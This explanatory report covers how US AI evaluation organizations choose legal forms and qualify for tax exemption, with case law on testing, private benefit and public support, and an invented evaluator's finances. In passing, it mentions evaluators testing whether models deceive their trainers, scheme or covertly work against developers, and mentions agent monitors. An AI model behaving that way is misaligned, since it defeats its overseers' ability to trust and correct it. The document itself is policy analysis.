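# Legal form, tax status and mission locks for AI evaluation organizations

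## What AI evaluators do, who pays them and which legal forms they use

AI evaluators are outside organizations that test AI models, or the safeguards AI companies build around them, and report what they find. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for dangerous behavior, such as a model deceiving the people who train it. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable ("frontier") models, mostly give evaluators access by choice. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it does so because outside assessments help to confirm its safety claims and catch what its own staff have overlooked.

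An evaluator needs its own legal form, or the use of another organization's, before it can sign contracts, hire staff or receive grants. The form determines who controls the organization, what money it can take and what happens to that money afterwards. For US evaluators, the main rules come from federal tax law and the company law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate.

### What evaluators produce

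Some evaluation work is free to read. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could include. The exercise covers whole companies instead of single models, and METR plans to repeat it periodically, regardless of product releases.

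Other work is confidential, at least at first. A developer gives an evaluator early or special access to a new model, and the evaluator agrees not to disclose most of what it sees. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, received both the final model and a "railfree" version, and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post. Commercial firms sell a similar service. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the AI security company Gray Swan offers private red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The buyer gets reproducible transcripts, judgments of how severe each failure is, and the raw data, all in a form it can cite. Confidential results often become public when the developer cites them. For example, OpenAI has cited tests by the security firm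 Irregular in its system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its behavior and how it was tested.

In a newer arrangement, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer. Apollo Research, which tests for "scheming" (a model covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend), is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. According to *About Apollo*, they will study OpenAI's models during training and internal use and write two public reports.

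Some evaluators also make software that monitors AI agents as they work and flags or blocks bad behavior. Apollo is building a monitor for coding agents, and Gray Swan sells one called Cygnal. The nonprofit lab Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analyzing what agents did. Monitors have more potential buyers than tests of unreleased models, because any business that runs AI agents might pay for a monitor, while the only natural buyer for such a test is the model's developer.

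Test environments are the least visible product. An evaluator builds a simulated setting, such as a computer network with something worth stealing in it, and observes what a model does there. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes a platform for running such simulations, which test how much a model could help an attacker and how well it resists attacks on itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind used the platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks, so an environment can be useful to people other than its builder.

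### Who pays

Philanthropists pay for much of the published work. METR's listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED) and several foundations and wealthy individuals. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, records two general grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving: $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

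AI developers are the obvious customers for tests of their own models, but their support can create a conflict of interest. They can pay evaluators fees or give them free use of models or computing power. METR accepts this free use but takes no money from AI companies. Developers' employees can also donate their own money, and such gifts made up more than a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025. Whether the law allows a given kind of support is often a poor guide to whether it biases an evaluator's judgment.

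Governments also buy these services, though on a smaller scale, judging by the organizations' own accounts. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, and Irregular works with the UK government on vetting the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Ordinary businesses buy monitoring and security products. Gray Swan, for instance, has a partnership with the data company Snowflake to bring Gray Swan's products to businesses that build on Snowflake's platform.

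Investors are the remaining source of money, and unlike donors and customers, they want a share of what the organization may one day be worth. Sequoia and Redpoint led $80 million of funding for Irregular. Gray Swan raised $40 million, and Apollo raised a seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) led by the venture firm 50Y. An organization can take investors' money only if it has shares to sell, which rules out one of the four forms below.

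### Four forms, three questions

The forms differ most clearly in who owns the organization, who may receive its profit, and who can sue when it neglects its purpose.

A charity is an organization exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. METR's *Privacy Notice* and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* both confirm that status. A charity has no owners, and it must put any surplus back into its purpose rather than pay it out as profit. Its board usually picks its own successors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein 2024) counts this as a serious weakness, because a charity has no shareholders to vote out a bad board or take it to court. Holding the board to account falls chiefly to the state attorney general, who has a whole state's charities to watch. Attorneys general do sometimes use this power.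 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had to reach a deal with those of California and Delaware before it could restructure in 2025, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*.

An ordinary company is a for-profit corporation with no public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Shareholders own it, elect its directors, and receive any profit through dividends or by selling their shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that under Delaware law, managers are supposed to put shareholder returns first when safety and profit conflict, though courts give them a good deal of room to judge what serves those returns. Shareholders can sue to protect their investment. If the company states its safety mission only on its website, nobody has a claim under company law when management drops it.

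A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is also a for-profit company owned by shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. In Delaware, only shareholders who together hold a minimum stake can sue over a failure to strike that balance, so the people the charter is supposed to benefit cannot. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that little stops a company from using the public benefit as a pretext. Some companies choose the form to protect a mission, including Apollo Research, which became a PBC in January 2026 (Apollo Research 2026).

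A hybrid structure ties a charity and a company together through ownership, contracts or shared people, so each of the three questions has two answers, one for each entity. The best-known example is OpenAI, an AI developer, where a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that outside investors fund. Among evaluators, Apollo is a borderline case because the nonprofit side of its old organization still had money to spend when the company launched.

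It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is a public benefit corporation (PBC) or an ordinary one. Goodfire, which develops methods for examining the inner workings of AI models, calls itself a public benefit corporation, as does Salesforce Ventures, an investor. HiddenLayer sells automated red teaming, mostly to businesses that use AI. Its *Master Terms* of June 2026 and its older *Master Services Agreement* both name the contracting party as "HiddenLayer, Inc., a Delaware corporation". Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* name "Gray Swan Security Inc." Both look like ordinary companies, but a Delaware PBC may also call itself "Inc.", and only the charter on file with the state would show which they are. Irregular announced its funding without naming its legal form, so it has no row in the table.

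| Form | Who owns it | Who may receive profit | Who can sue if it neglects its purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | No one; a board governs it | No one; any surplus stays with the purpose | Chiefly the state attorney general | METR, Transluce |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Apollo Research (since January 2026), Goodfire |
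| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | No one on behalf of a public purpose; shareholders can sue over their own financial interests | HiddenLayer and Gray Swan, judging by the names in their contracts |
| Hybrid structure | No one owns the charity; the charity, investors or both own the company | The company's shareholders, which may include the charity | The attorney general for the charity; shareholders for the company | OpenAI (an AI developer, not an evaluator) |

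A new evaluation organization can delay choosing a legal form through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity houses a project and receives tax-deductible gifts for it. The project works under the sponsor's tax exemption, and the sponsor is legally responsible for how the project spends the money.

Several of these organizations started as fiscally sponsored projects or under a similar arrangement. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, was a sponsored project of the Players Philanthropy Fund for most of 2022 and incorporated that October, according to its *Financials and Transparency* page. METR began as ARC Evaluations, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and the fundraising page *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)* directed donations to that charity. Apollo had a fiscal sponsor until it became a company.

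Developers do not seem to insist on any one form. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, the company named four outside organizations whose staff would work inside it: METR and Transluce, which are charities, and Apollo and Goodfire, which are PBCs. (Safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access fell well short of what OpenAI had promised.)

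The assignments do not sort neatly by legal form either. On paper, Apollo's task is closer to METR's than to that of Goodfire, the other PBC. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Apollo will check whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. All three plan public reports. Goodfire will analyze the insides of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work.

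### An invented evaluator

To put the choice in dollars, suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $8 million. Philanthropic grants provide $5 million, which pays for published risk assessments. AI developers pay the other $3 million for confidential tests of their models. The evaluator's engineers have also written a monitoring tool that some businesses would like to buy.

The evaluator's $8 million budget is realistic for the field, judging by Epoch AI's grants, although a single grant may cover more than one year. Its income mix is less conservative, with developers supplying 37.5%. FAR.AI caps its own revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of the total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*, which would allow $800,000 on a budget of $8 million.

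Suppose the evaluator ends the year with $500,000 left over. As a charity, it would have to keep the money for later work. As a PBC or an ordinary company, it could pay tax on the money and distribute the rest to its shareholders as a dividend. As a hybrid, it would first have to work out which half had earned the money.

Its founders have a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

- Does testing AI models count as scientific, educational or charitable work, or as testing for public safety? Any of these could support a tax exemption, on different conditions.
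- If the evaluator becomes a charity, can it keep charging developers $3 million a year without serving their private interests too much, and does it owe tax on the fees?
- How hard may its staff push for a law, say one that would require outside testing of frontier models?
- Should it be a company instead? If so, is a public benefit worth writing into the charter?
- Could a charity keep the grants while a separate company sells the monitoring tool, and who would then control whom?
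- If it starts as a charity and wants to become a company later, what must the new company pay for the software and test data that donors' gifts built? Apollo hired an outside firm to value what it transferred, then bought it at that price.
- What can the founders put in the charter, or in a contract, to stop later owners from abandoning the mission, and would it still hold once an investor has a veto over major decisions or a buyer makes a very large offer?

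## Qualifying as a charity: which exempt purpose fits AI testing

The invented evaluator's founders expect most of their money to come from grants, and donors to most charities can deduct their gifts, so a charity is the natural form to try first. To get charity status, the founders must show the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, that the organization passes two tests in *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), the IRS's main regulation on charities.

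The organizational test concerns only the founding documents. These must limit the organization to exempt purposes, give it no express power to do much else, and commit its assets to an exempt purpose or to a government if it closes. An organization whose charter is too broad fails the test even if it has done good work for years. In *Determination Letter 202126024* (2021), the IRS denied exemption to a health research and software organization partly because its founding document did not limit its purposes.

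Under the operational test, an organization must engage primarily in activities that accomplish an exempt purpose. Anything else can be no more than an "insubstantial part" of its work, which the regulation doesn't define as a percentage. The organization must also serve public rather than private interests. Confidential tests bring in 37.5% of the invented evaluator's revenue, which is hard to call insubstantial, so the founders want those tests themselves to serve an exempt purpose. However, a charity may carry on research that serves no exempt purpose, as long as that is not its primary purpose.

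The IRS will grant the exemption if the organization actually serves any of the listed purposes, even if the founders claimed a different one on their application. The purposes still differ in what an evaluator must show, and under one of them donations are not tax-deductible.

### Scientific research in the public interest

Scientific research, whether basic or applied, is the closest fit for most of what evaluators do. But the regulation excludes work that companies ordinarily do in the course of business, such as the ordinary testing or inspection of products.

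Courts had drawn a similar line before the regulation existed. In the 1930s Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit controlled by fire insurers, tested manufacturers' products for hazards. It labeled and publicized the products that passed but did not publicize failures. Manufacturers' fees supplied almost all its income and left a surplus of $183,339 in 1937, while individual buyers could not get a product tested. In *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, Judge Minton (1943), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, called this "science for the sake of business" and denied the exemption. Any benefit to the public was incidental, and many commercial laboratories did the same work for profit.

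A confidential test of an unreleased AI model shares the worst of these facts, since the manufacturer pays and the public isn't told if the model fails. The hypothetical evaluator is better placed in other ways because most of its money comes from grants, no industry controls its board, and it publishes risk assessments.

In a later case, *Midwest Research Institute v. United States*, the IRS had taxed a Kansas City charity's income from 1,218 contract research projects for private sponsors. Judge Sachs (1983) concluded that the exclusion for ordinary testing was partly a concession to commercial testing laboratories, which feared that tax exemption for research institutes would hurt them. Sachs therefore read the exclusion narrowly, as covering repetitive work by staff without scientific sophistication to check whether an item met a specification. He counted testing a scientific hypothesis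 as research, even when a company paid for it.

The institute recovered most of its money. One exception was the fees it charged companies to apply a solid lubricant to their parts. Developing the lubricant for the space program was research, but Sachs treated applying it as a taxable service. Renting out time on the institute's computer was also taxable. Judge Fagg (1984) upheld the outcome on appeal in *Midwest Research Institute v. United States*. By then, some testing projects had also been classed as taxable.

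The lubricant is probably the most useful part of the case for an AI evaluator. Building a new environment to find out whether a model will deceive its overseers is research in any ordinary sense. Running the finished test on each developer's next model for a fee looks more like applying the lubricant, especially if the testing is mostly automated. The evaluator's best argument is that the reruns contribute to further research, for instance on how fast a dangerous capability is growing. Sachs left room for this argument by contrasting the lubricant with the cones that a ceramics foundation made and sold for measuring kiln heat, because selling the cones helped to improve ceramics.

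In 1985, the IRS lost a similar case in the Claims Court over a research institute affiliated with the Illinois Institute of Technology. According to Quimbee's case summary, *IIT Research Institute v. United States*, the agency challenged 24 contracts that only qualified engineers and scientists could perform, though they did not differ materially from 34 others it had reviewed but not challenged. Begovic's summary, *Illinois Institute of Technology Research Institute v. U.S*, records testimony that the institute was not commercializing any product or process, which an evaluator that sold its own monitoring tool could not claim.

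Genuine research must also be in the public interest. In the Kansas City case, Midwest Research Institute did not have to publish its results because it relied on a provision for research that attracts industry to a region. That provision does not suit AI evaluators, which have a different purpose. Research for the US government or a state also qualifies automatically, but the provision does not mention foreign governments, so a contract like METR's with the European AI Office would need another justification. Most evaluators would therefore have to meet the public interest requirement by publishing their results.

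*Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) covers publication when a company pays for the research. (A revenue ruling is the IRS's published answer to a particular set of facts.) The sponsor may own the resulting patents, provided that the researchers publish substantially everything useful in the results reasonably promptly. They may delay publication while the sponsor secures its patents or copyrights, but they may not withhold or delay results to protect the sponsor's business secrets or to let it control the timing of disclosure.

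Confidential pre-release tests conflict with this rule. If the evaluator finishes a test three weeks before a model's launch and publishes on launch day, the delay is short, but it is meant to suit the developer's schedule, which the ruling does not allow for. If the developer can block the report altogether, the test does not qualify. A report that leaves out details because they would help someone build a weapon is a harder case. The secrecy is then meant to protect the public rather than the sponsor's business, and the ruling does not cover that.

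Publishing the results may not be enough to qualify either. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968) concerned a nonprofit that ran the clinical trials drug companies needed to get their drugs approved for sale. The companies chose the drugs and supplied all the income. Medical journals were free to publish the results, but the IRS still ruled that the nonprofit did not qualify, because trials are an ordinary part of a drug company's business. The need for highly qualified staff did not change the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Sachs's later emphasis on scientific sophistication.

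The facts of drug testing are uncomfortably close to those of a paid pre-release test of an AI model. Drug trials are compulsory, whereas developers mostly submit to testing by choice, but this difference is a weaker argument for exemption than it seems. In *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS refused exemption to an organization that certified cargo containers against voluntary standards. Shippers could legally use an uncertified container, but foreign ports might delay it or turn it away, so the certificate mainly served the shippers' business.

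A better reply is that the evaluator's purpose is to learn about AI, whatever the developer does with the results. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Says Research Charity Will Keep Its Tax Exemption* describes a charity that studied how well a company's medical imaging method identified various conditions. The charity designed the studies, and company representatives could only observe. The IRS accepted this as research in the public interest, even though the company could use resulting inventions without paying royalties. It noted that the charity was not testing a product to qualify it for sale. An evaluator that chooses its own questions and methods and publishes the results can cite this ruling, but one that runs the developer's checklist so that the developer can approve a launch is much closer to the drug trials.

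The IRS still uses the old rulings. In *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017), it relied on both the drug ruling and the publication ruling to deny exemption to an organization that ran company-sponsored trials. The health research organization it turned down in 2021 got all its income from three service contracts. Such letters bind the IRS only in the applicant's own case, but they are a fair guide to how its staff think.

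An evaluator cannot qualify as a scientific organization if it keeps more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights or processes from its research without making them available to the public on equal terms. This could be a problem for an evaluator that keeps its test environments secret so that developers cannot train models on them. An evaluator also cannot qualify if it does research only for its creators, unless they are charities. Developers who set up an evaluator only to test their own models would do better to form a trade association, an option that the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 69-632* (1969) left open for one industry's research group.

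### Education

Under the regulation, education includes instructing the public on subjects useful to the individual and beneficial to the community. An evaluator's published reports fit this definition well. METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what AI systems can do and the risks they carry. Publishing that evidence is education, even if an IRS examiner disputes whether discovering it qualifies.

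The closest precedent is *Rev. Rul. 68-164* (1968), in which the IRS granted exemption to a nonprofit that developed safety standards for small boats and explained them to the public and the industry through lectures, meetings and free publications. By analogy, an evaluator could publish standards for testing AI agents and teach others to use them. The boat organization did no testing of its own, however, so the ruling supports the publishing side of an evaluator's work but has little bearing on the rest.

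An educational charity may argue for a point of view if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A report that announced that a model was dangerous but withheld the evidence might not qualify as educational. Confidential tests have a more obvious problem, because a private report instructs only the developer. Publishing other material may not solve it. Underwriters' Laboratories had films, bulletins and radio publicity, but Minton thought their purpose was to promote the testing business.

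### Lessening the burdens of government

The legal meaning of "charitable" includes lessening the burdens of government. To qualify on this basis, an evaluator must show that a government regards testing AI models as its own job and that the evaluator's work actually reduces that burden. It is not enough that the work seems like something a government should do. Good evidence would be a written agreement in which a federal or state agency assigns the evaluator tests the agency would otherwise have to run.

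Contact with officials is weaker evidence. METR belongs to a federal consortium on AI safety and a California cybersecurity task force, but membership alone would not show that either government had handed over any work. The cargo container organization tested against a federal agency's standards and still lost. This route therefore suits an evaluator with a substantial government program, but would poorly suit the invented evaluator, whose customers are all developers.

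### Testing for public safety

"Testing for public safety" sounds like an obvious fit for an AI evaluator. Congress added this purpose to section 501(c)(3) in 1954, eleven years after Underwriters' Laboratories lost its case. The regulation's definition includes testing whether consumer products are safe for the general public to use.

The model case is *Rev. Rul. 65-61* (1965), in which the IRS granted an exemption to a nonprofit that tested stoves, fuel tanks and other equipment for pleasure boats. Its main members were engine and boat manufacturers and marine insurers, much like the interests behind Underwriters' Laboratories. But Congress had since changed the law, and the organization also operated differently from Underwriters' Laboratories. It let any manufacturer submit a product, could not charge more in fees than it needed to operate, and regularly published its standards to tell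 the public which materials had met them.

A chatbot that anyone can download is a consumer product, just as a boat stove is, but an unreleased model may not be. In the drug ruling, the IRS reasoned that a drug awaiting approval was not yet a consumer product, and that testing it was a service to its manufacturer. The container ruling is also a problem for evaluators of models sold mainly to businesses, because the IRS thought that an unsafe container would affect the general public only incidentally. An evaluator could reasonably reply that a model that helps someone attack a power grid does more than incidental harm to the public, because it harms people who have never used it.

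An AI evaluation organization could be worse off if the IRS classifies it as a public safety tester, because donors could not deduct their gifts. Section 170 of the tax code, which governs deductions for gifts, lists scientific, educational and charitable purposes but omits testing for public safety. The boat equipment tester was exempt from tax, but the IRS held in the same ruling that gifts to it were not deductible. If a donor's deductions save 35 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift costs the donor $650,000 when it goes to a scientific charity and the full $1 million when it goes to a public safety tester.

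Grants to public safety testers also create a problem for private foundations. Most foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-27* (2025) classes such grants as "non-qualifying distributions", which do not count toward that total. The invented evaluator depends on grants, so its charter should name scientific and educational purposes and leave out public safety testing. This wording will not protect donors, though, if the organization mostly certifies products and does little research.

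### Showing enough public support

A charity that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) is a private foundation unless it fits one of the exceptions that make it a public charity. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and face strict limits on dealings with insiders, and their donors have lower deduction ceilings. A foundation that gives a grant to a private foundation must also supervise how the recipient spends the money, which many foundations would rather avoid.

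The usual exception for a grant-funded research charity depends on how broad its support is. At least one third must come from the public or from governments over a five-year period, which was introduced by the regulations in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Final, Temporary Regs Implementing Redesigned Form 990*. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, but the total includes them in full. Grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities are generally exempt from the 2% cap.

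Suppose the hypothetical evaluator receives $25 million in grants over five years, including $15 million from one private donor. Only $500,000 of that donor's money, or 2% of the total, counts as public support. The other $10 million counts in full if no private donor gave more than $500,000 of it. Public support is then $10.5 million, or 42% of the total, and the evaluator passes.

If the same donor gives $20 million and everyone else gives $5 million, the evaluator has the same amount to spend, but public support drops to $5.5 million, or 22%.

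An evaluator can still qualify through a fallback test if at least 10% of its support comes from the public or government. It must show that it continually tries to attract such support, and the IRS then weighs other facts, such as whether the board represents the public or just the main donor. Research that the public widely uses counts in a charity's favor, which helps an evaluator that publishes. Because the result depends on judgment, a cautious funder may not want to rely on it. A charity that passes in one year keeps its status for the next, and it can sometimes leave a large, unexpected gift out of the calculation.

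The public support test depends on how many donors a charity has, and little on where they work. Close family members count as one donor, but colleagues at the same company normally count separately. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. If many employees gave modest amounts, all of that money could count as public support. A charity can therefore pass the test comfortably even if much of its money comes from people with a stake in the companies it evaluates.

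### How developers' fees count

The grants test excludes fees for work that serves the charity's exempt purpose from both the numerator and the denominator, so the hypothetical evaluator's $15 million in developer fees over five years would leave its 42% unchanged. If the confidential tests counted as unrelated business, their profit would be added to total support and lower the percentage slightly.

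Section 509(a)(2) offers a different test, for charities that earn much of their income by charging for their services. Fees from exempt work count as public support, but only up to $5,000 or 1% of the charity's total support for the year, whichever is more, from each payer. Gifts from substantial contributors, broadly those who have given over $5,000 and more than 2% of all contributions, do not count. Public support must exceed one third of total support, and there is no 10% fallback. Investment income plus after-tax unrelated business income cannot exceed one third.

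With $8 million in yearly support, the evaluator can count at most $80,000 a year from each payer as public support. If five developers each pay $600,000 a year, only $400,000 of the $3 million counts each year, or $2 million over five years. With the $10 million from smaller donors, public support over the five years is $12 million out of $40 million, or 30%. To count all its fees, the evaluator would need at least 38 customers, and there are not that many frontier developers.

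| Test, and support over five years | Public support | Total support | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants test; largest donor gives $15 million | $10.5 million | $25 million | 42% | Passes |
| Grants test; largest donor gives $20 million | $5.5 million | $25 million | 22% | Needs the 10% fallback |
| Section 509(a)(2); largest donor gives $15 million, five developers pay $15 million in fees | $12 million | $40 million | 30% | Fails |

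The hypothetical evaluator should therefore rely on the grants test. An evaluator funded entirely by fees from five developers would fail that test because it has no grants, and only 5% of its support would count as public under section 509(a)(2). Testing for public safety would be a much more attractive purpose for it. Organizations with that purpose are public charities without having to pass a support test. Gifts to them are not deductible, but that would not matter to an evaluator with no donors.

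## Charging AI developers: private benefit and tax on fees

Passing a public support test only keeps a charity out of the private foundation rules. The hypothetical evaluator must still show that it can take $3 million a year from AI developers and remain a charity. Charities may charge for their work, but three rules that people often confuse limit how they do so.

The ban on private inurement stops a charity's earnings from flowing to the people who control it. The limit on private benefit covers everyone the work serves, including outsiders such as a developer that pays for a test. A charity can lose its exemption for inurement or too much private benefit. Profit from a regular trade that does not further the charity's purpose is unrelated business income, and usually the only consequence is that the charity owes tax on it.

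### Private inurement

Even a small amount of inurement breaks the rule against it. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), a staff handbook without legal force, adds that good charitable work is no defense. It counts officers, directors, founders, key employees and even contributors as possible insiders, depending on who really controls the organization.

Insiders may still receive reasonable pay, which matters to evaluators because they recruit from the same small pool as developers. METR said in a fundraising post that it was competing directly with AI companies for researchers. A high salary is not inurement if the same skills would cost about as much elsewhere, so the board should keep records of comparable offers.

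If the invented evaluator instead overpaid its founder by $100,000, the founder would owe a 25% excise tax, or $25,000, plus another $200,000 if the overpayment wasn't corrected in time. A director who knowingly approved the payment could owe $10,000.

A developer that only buys tests is not an insider, but it could become one if it also controlled the evaluator's board. Underwriters' Laboratories had this problem, among others. The Board of Tax Appeals found in the 1942 decision that Minton reviewed that part of the laboratory's earnings inured to private parties.

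### Private benefit

For most evaluators, private benefit is the bigger worry. The IRS allows it only if it is incidental in both kind (a necessary by-product of work that helps the public) and amount (insubstantial compared with the public benefit).

*Private Benefit Under IRC 501(c)(3)*, a training text for IRS staff by Megosh, Scollick and colleagues, illustrates the difference in kind with two local groups. One treated the water of a large lake that the public used for recreation. The IRS accepted it as a charity because it could not treat the water without also helping the owners of shoreline property. The other planted trees and picked up litter on a single city block, and only people who lived, owned property or ran businesses there could join. The IRS refused to accept it as a charity because it mainly improved its own members' property.

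It is harder to say how much private benefit is too much. In final rules published in the Federal Register (2008), the Treasury Department declined a commenter's request to address this. The IRS guide does give an example of too much private benefit, in which a nonprofit gallery showed local artists' work, kept 10% of each sale and passed the other 90% to the artist.

Some of the advice from Megosh and colleagues works against an evaluator with a few large customers. They tell staff to weigh private benefit against the public benefit of the specific activity, not of everything the organization does. They also treat a benefit as more suspect if it goes to a small group or if staff can put an exact figure on it. A $600,000 contract to test one company's model meets both conditions.

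The invented evaluator therefore cannot rely on its published reports to make up for its confidential tests. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945). The bureau taught merchants to trade honestly and consumers to avoid fraud, and it claimed an exemption from social security taxes as an educational body. But it also aimed to promote a profitable business community, and the Court ruled that a single non-educational purpose, if substantial, "will destroy the exemption". Courts apply the same rule to section 501(c)(3). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit quoted it in 2025, in a dispute over whether Mayo, an academic medical center, owed tax on unrelated income.

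The beneficiaries do not have to be insiders. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the U.S. Tax Court denied a tax exemption to a school for campaign managers and other campaign staff because its graduates' work benefited Republican candidates and party bodies more than incidentally. The court did not doubt that the school taught real skills. The school had grown out of a training program run by the National Republican Congressional Committee, which gave it furniture and computers, and the committee's executive director was one of the school's first directors.

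Megosh and colleagues think the school would probably have qualified if it had been truly nonpartisan. They compare it with an exempt organization that taught banking to employees of any bank in its area, which they say would not have qualified if it had trained only one bank's staff. By the same reasoning, an evaluator is more likely to qualify if it studies a risk across many developers' models than if it helps one developer with its own models.

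### The steel auditor

The nearest precedent for a paid AI evaluator is *Quality Auditing Co. v. Commissioner*, a 2000 U.S. Tax Court case. The American Institute of Steel Construction, a trade association, certified that companies making structural steel had adequate quality controls. Government agencies and private builders had asked for such a program in the 1960s because few could check bidders themselves.

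The association first hired a for-profit auditor, but the auditor would not reinvest enough of its fees in training. The association then paid to set up a nonprofit to do the audits. Steel companies paid the association between $3,200 and $6,900 for a first audit, and the association paid the nonprofit a fee meant to roughly cover its costs. The public could see which companies had passed, but not the audit reports.

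The nonprofit lost even though the IRS did not allege inurement and Judge Nims accepted that the audits made buildings and bridges safer. Nims reasoned that steel companies would not pay for certification unless they expected it to make them money, and that the association existed to help its industry. The nonprofit had not shown that these private interests were insubstantial compared with the public benefit. Most steel structures in the US did not require certified companies, and the auditors examined companies' procedures, not the finished bridges.

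Much of this applies to confidential AI tests. A developer that pays for one probably hopes for a smoother launch, or for a result it can cite to reassure customers. Like the steel auditor, an evaluator that reviews a company's safeguards is auditing procedures rather than a finished product. The steel auditor lost even though it charged only enough to cover its costs and had no competitors.

The invented evaluator has a stronger case than the steel auditor, whose only income came from the trade association and two of whose five directors held their seats because of their posts there. The evaluator differs because it receives grants, publishes reports and tests the models themselves. The grants and reports also distinguish it from Underwriters' Laboratories. An evaluator that the leading developers set up through their own trade association would be much harder to distinguish from the steel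 auditor.

### Does charging make an evaluator too commercial?

Courts sometimes deny tax exemption to an organization that operates too much like a business, under what tax lawyers call the commerciality doctrine. In the U.S. Tax Court's *B.S.W. Group, Inc. v. Comm* (1978), a consulting organization that planned to charge at or close to cost still lost, partly because it could not show that it would not compete with commercial firms. In *Asmark Institute, Incorporated v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2011), the Tax Court gave six grounds for denying exemption to an organization that served farm retailers, including competition and the fact that all its clients were for-profit.

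A safety mission does not necessarily help. The U.S. Tax Court ruled against Abovo, which wanted to offer patient-safety consulting, because the service would be commercial and would serve a private individual's interest. The court still applies the doctrine. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Operational Test Failure* (2025) describes its October 2025 ruling against Coaches 101, a New Jersey nonprofit, over commercial activities and private benefit.

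These cases are awkward for an evaluator that sells confidential red teaming, because it competes with firms such as Gray Swan and Irregular and all its paying customers are for-profit developers.

There is a good case against the doctrine, however. Section 501(c)(3) does not mention commerciality. *26 CFR § 1.501(c)(3)-1* (2019) lets a charity run a business as a substantial part of its activities if the business furthers its exempt purpose and the charity does not exist mainly to run an unrelated one. Congress also chose to tax charities' unrelated profits, which would make little sense if any commercial sideline ended the exemption. In the Midwest Research Institute case that Sachs decided, the government did not challenge the institute's exemption despite its private contracts, and the dispute concerned only $461,958 in tax for 1962 to 1970.

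The cases are easiest to reconcile if charging fees is treated as evidence of an organization's purpose but does not automatically disqualify it. The U.S. Court of Claims took roughly this approach in *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* (1962). It treated profit as relevant but not decisive, though it still found that the institute had a substantial business purpose. The steel auditor and B.S.W. Group did essentially nothing besides the paid service. The invented evaluator also does $5 million a year of other work, which helps its case, and turning down paid tests that taught it nothing new would help further.

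### Three contracts compared

Suppose the evaluator replaced its current $3 million in fees with three $1 million contracts. In the first, a developer pays for an evaluation and the evaluator publishes everything. In the second, the evaluator red-teams a developer's model and only the developer sees the results. In the third, the evaluator supplies a simulated computer network in which a developer will train its next model.

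**The published evaluation** is the safest of the three. In its 1976 ruling on company-sponsored research, the IRS treated research as in the public interest if the results were published promptly, so the fee should not be unrelated business income. The developer benefits too, but an evaluator can hardly tell the public what a model can do without also telling the developer. Similarly, the lake group could not clean the water without helping the owners on the shore.

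Publishing research does not by itself rule out private benefit. In Rev. Rul. 69-632, the IRS considered an industry association that published its research and licensed the resulting patents free to any applicant that met its quality standards. The IRS guide still lists the ruling as an example of private benefit, because the research aimed to find new uses for the industry's products. An evaluator should therefore choose questions that matter to the public, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, over questions that mainly interest the developer, such as whether its model writes better marketing copy than a rival's.

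Withholding the results of **confidential red teaming** can change how the fees are taxed. The organization in the 1976 ruling was an exempt scientific charity that generally published its work but occasionally agreed to keep a sponsor's results secret for business reasons. Although the secret research could be just as good, the IRS classed those projects as an unrelated business because they contributed little to the charity's purpose except money.

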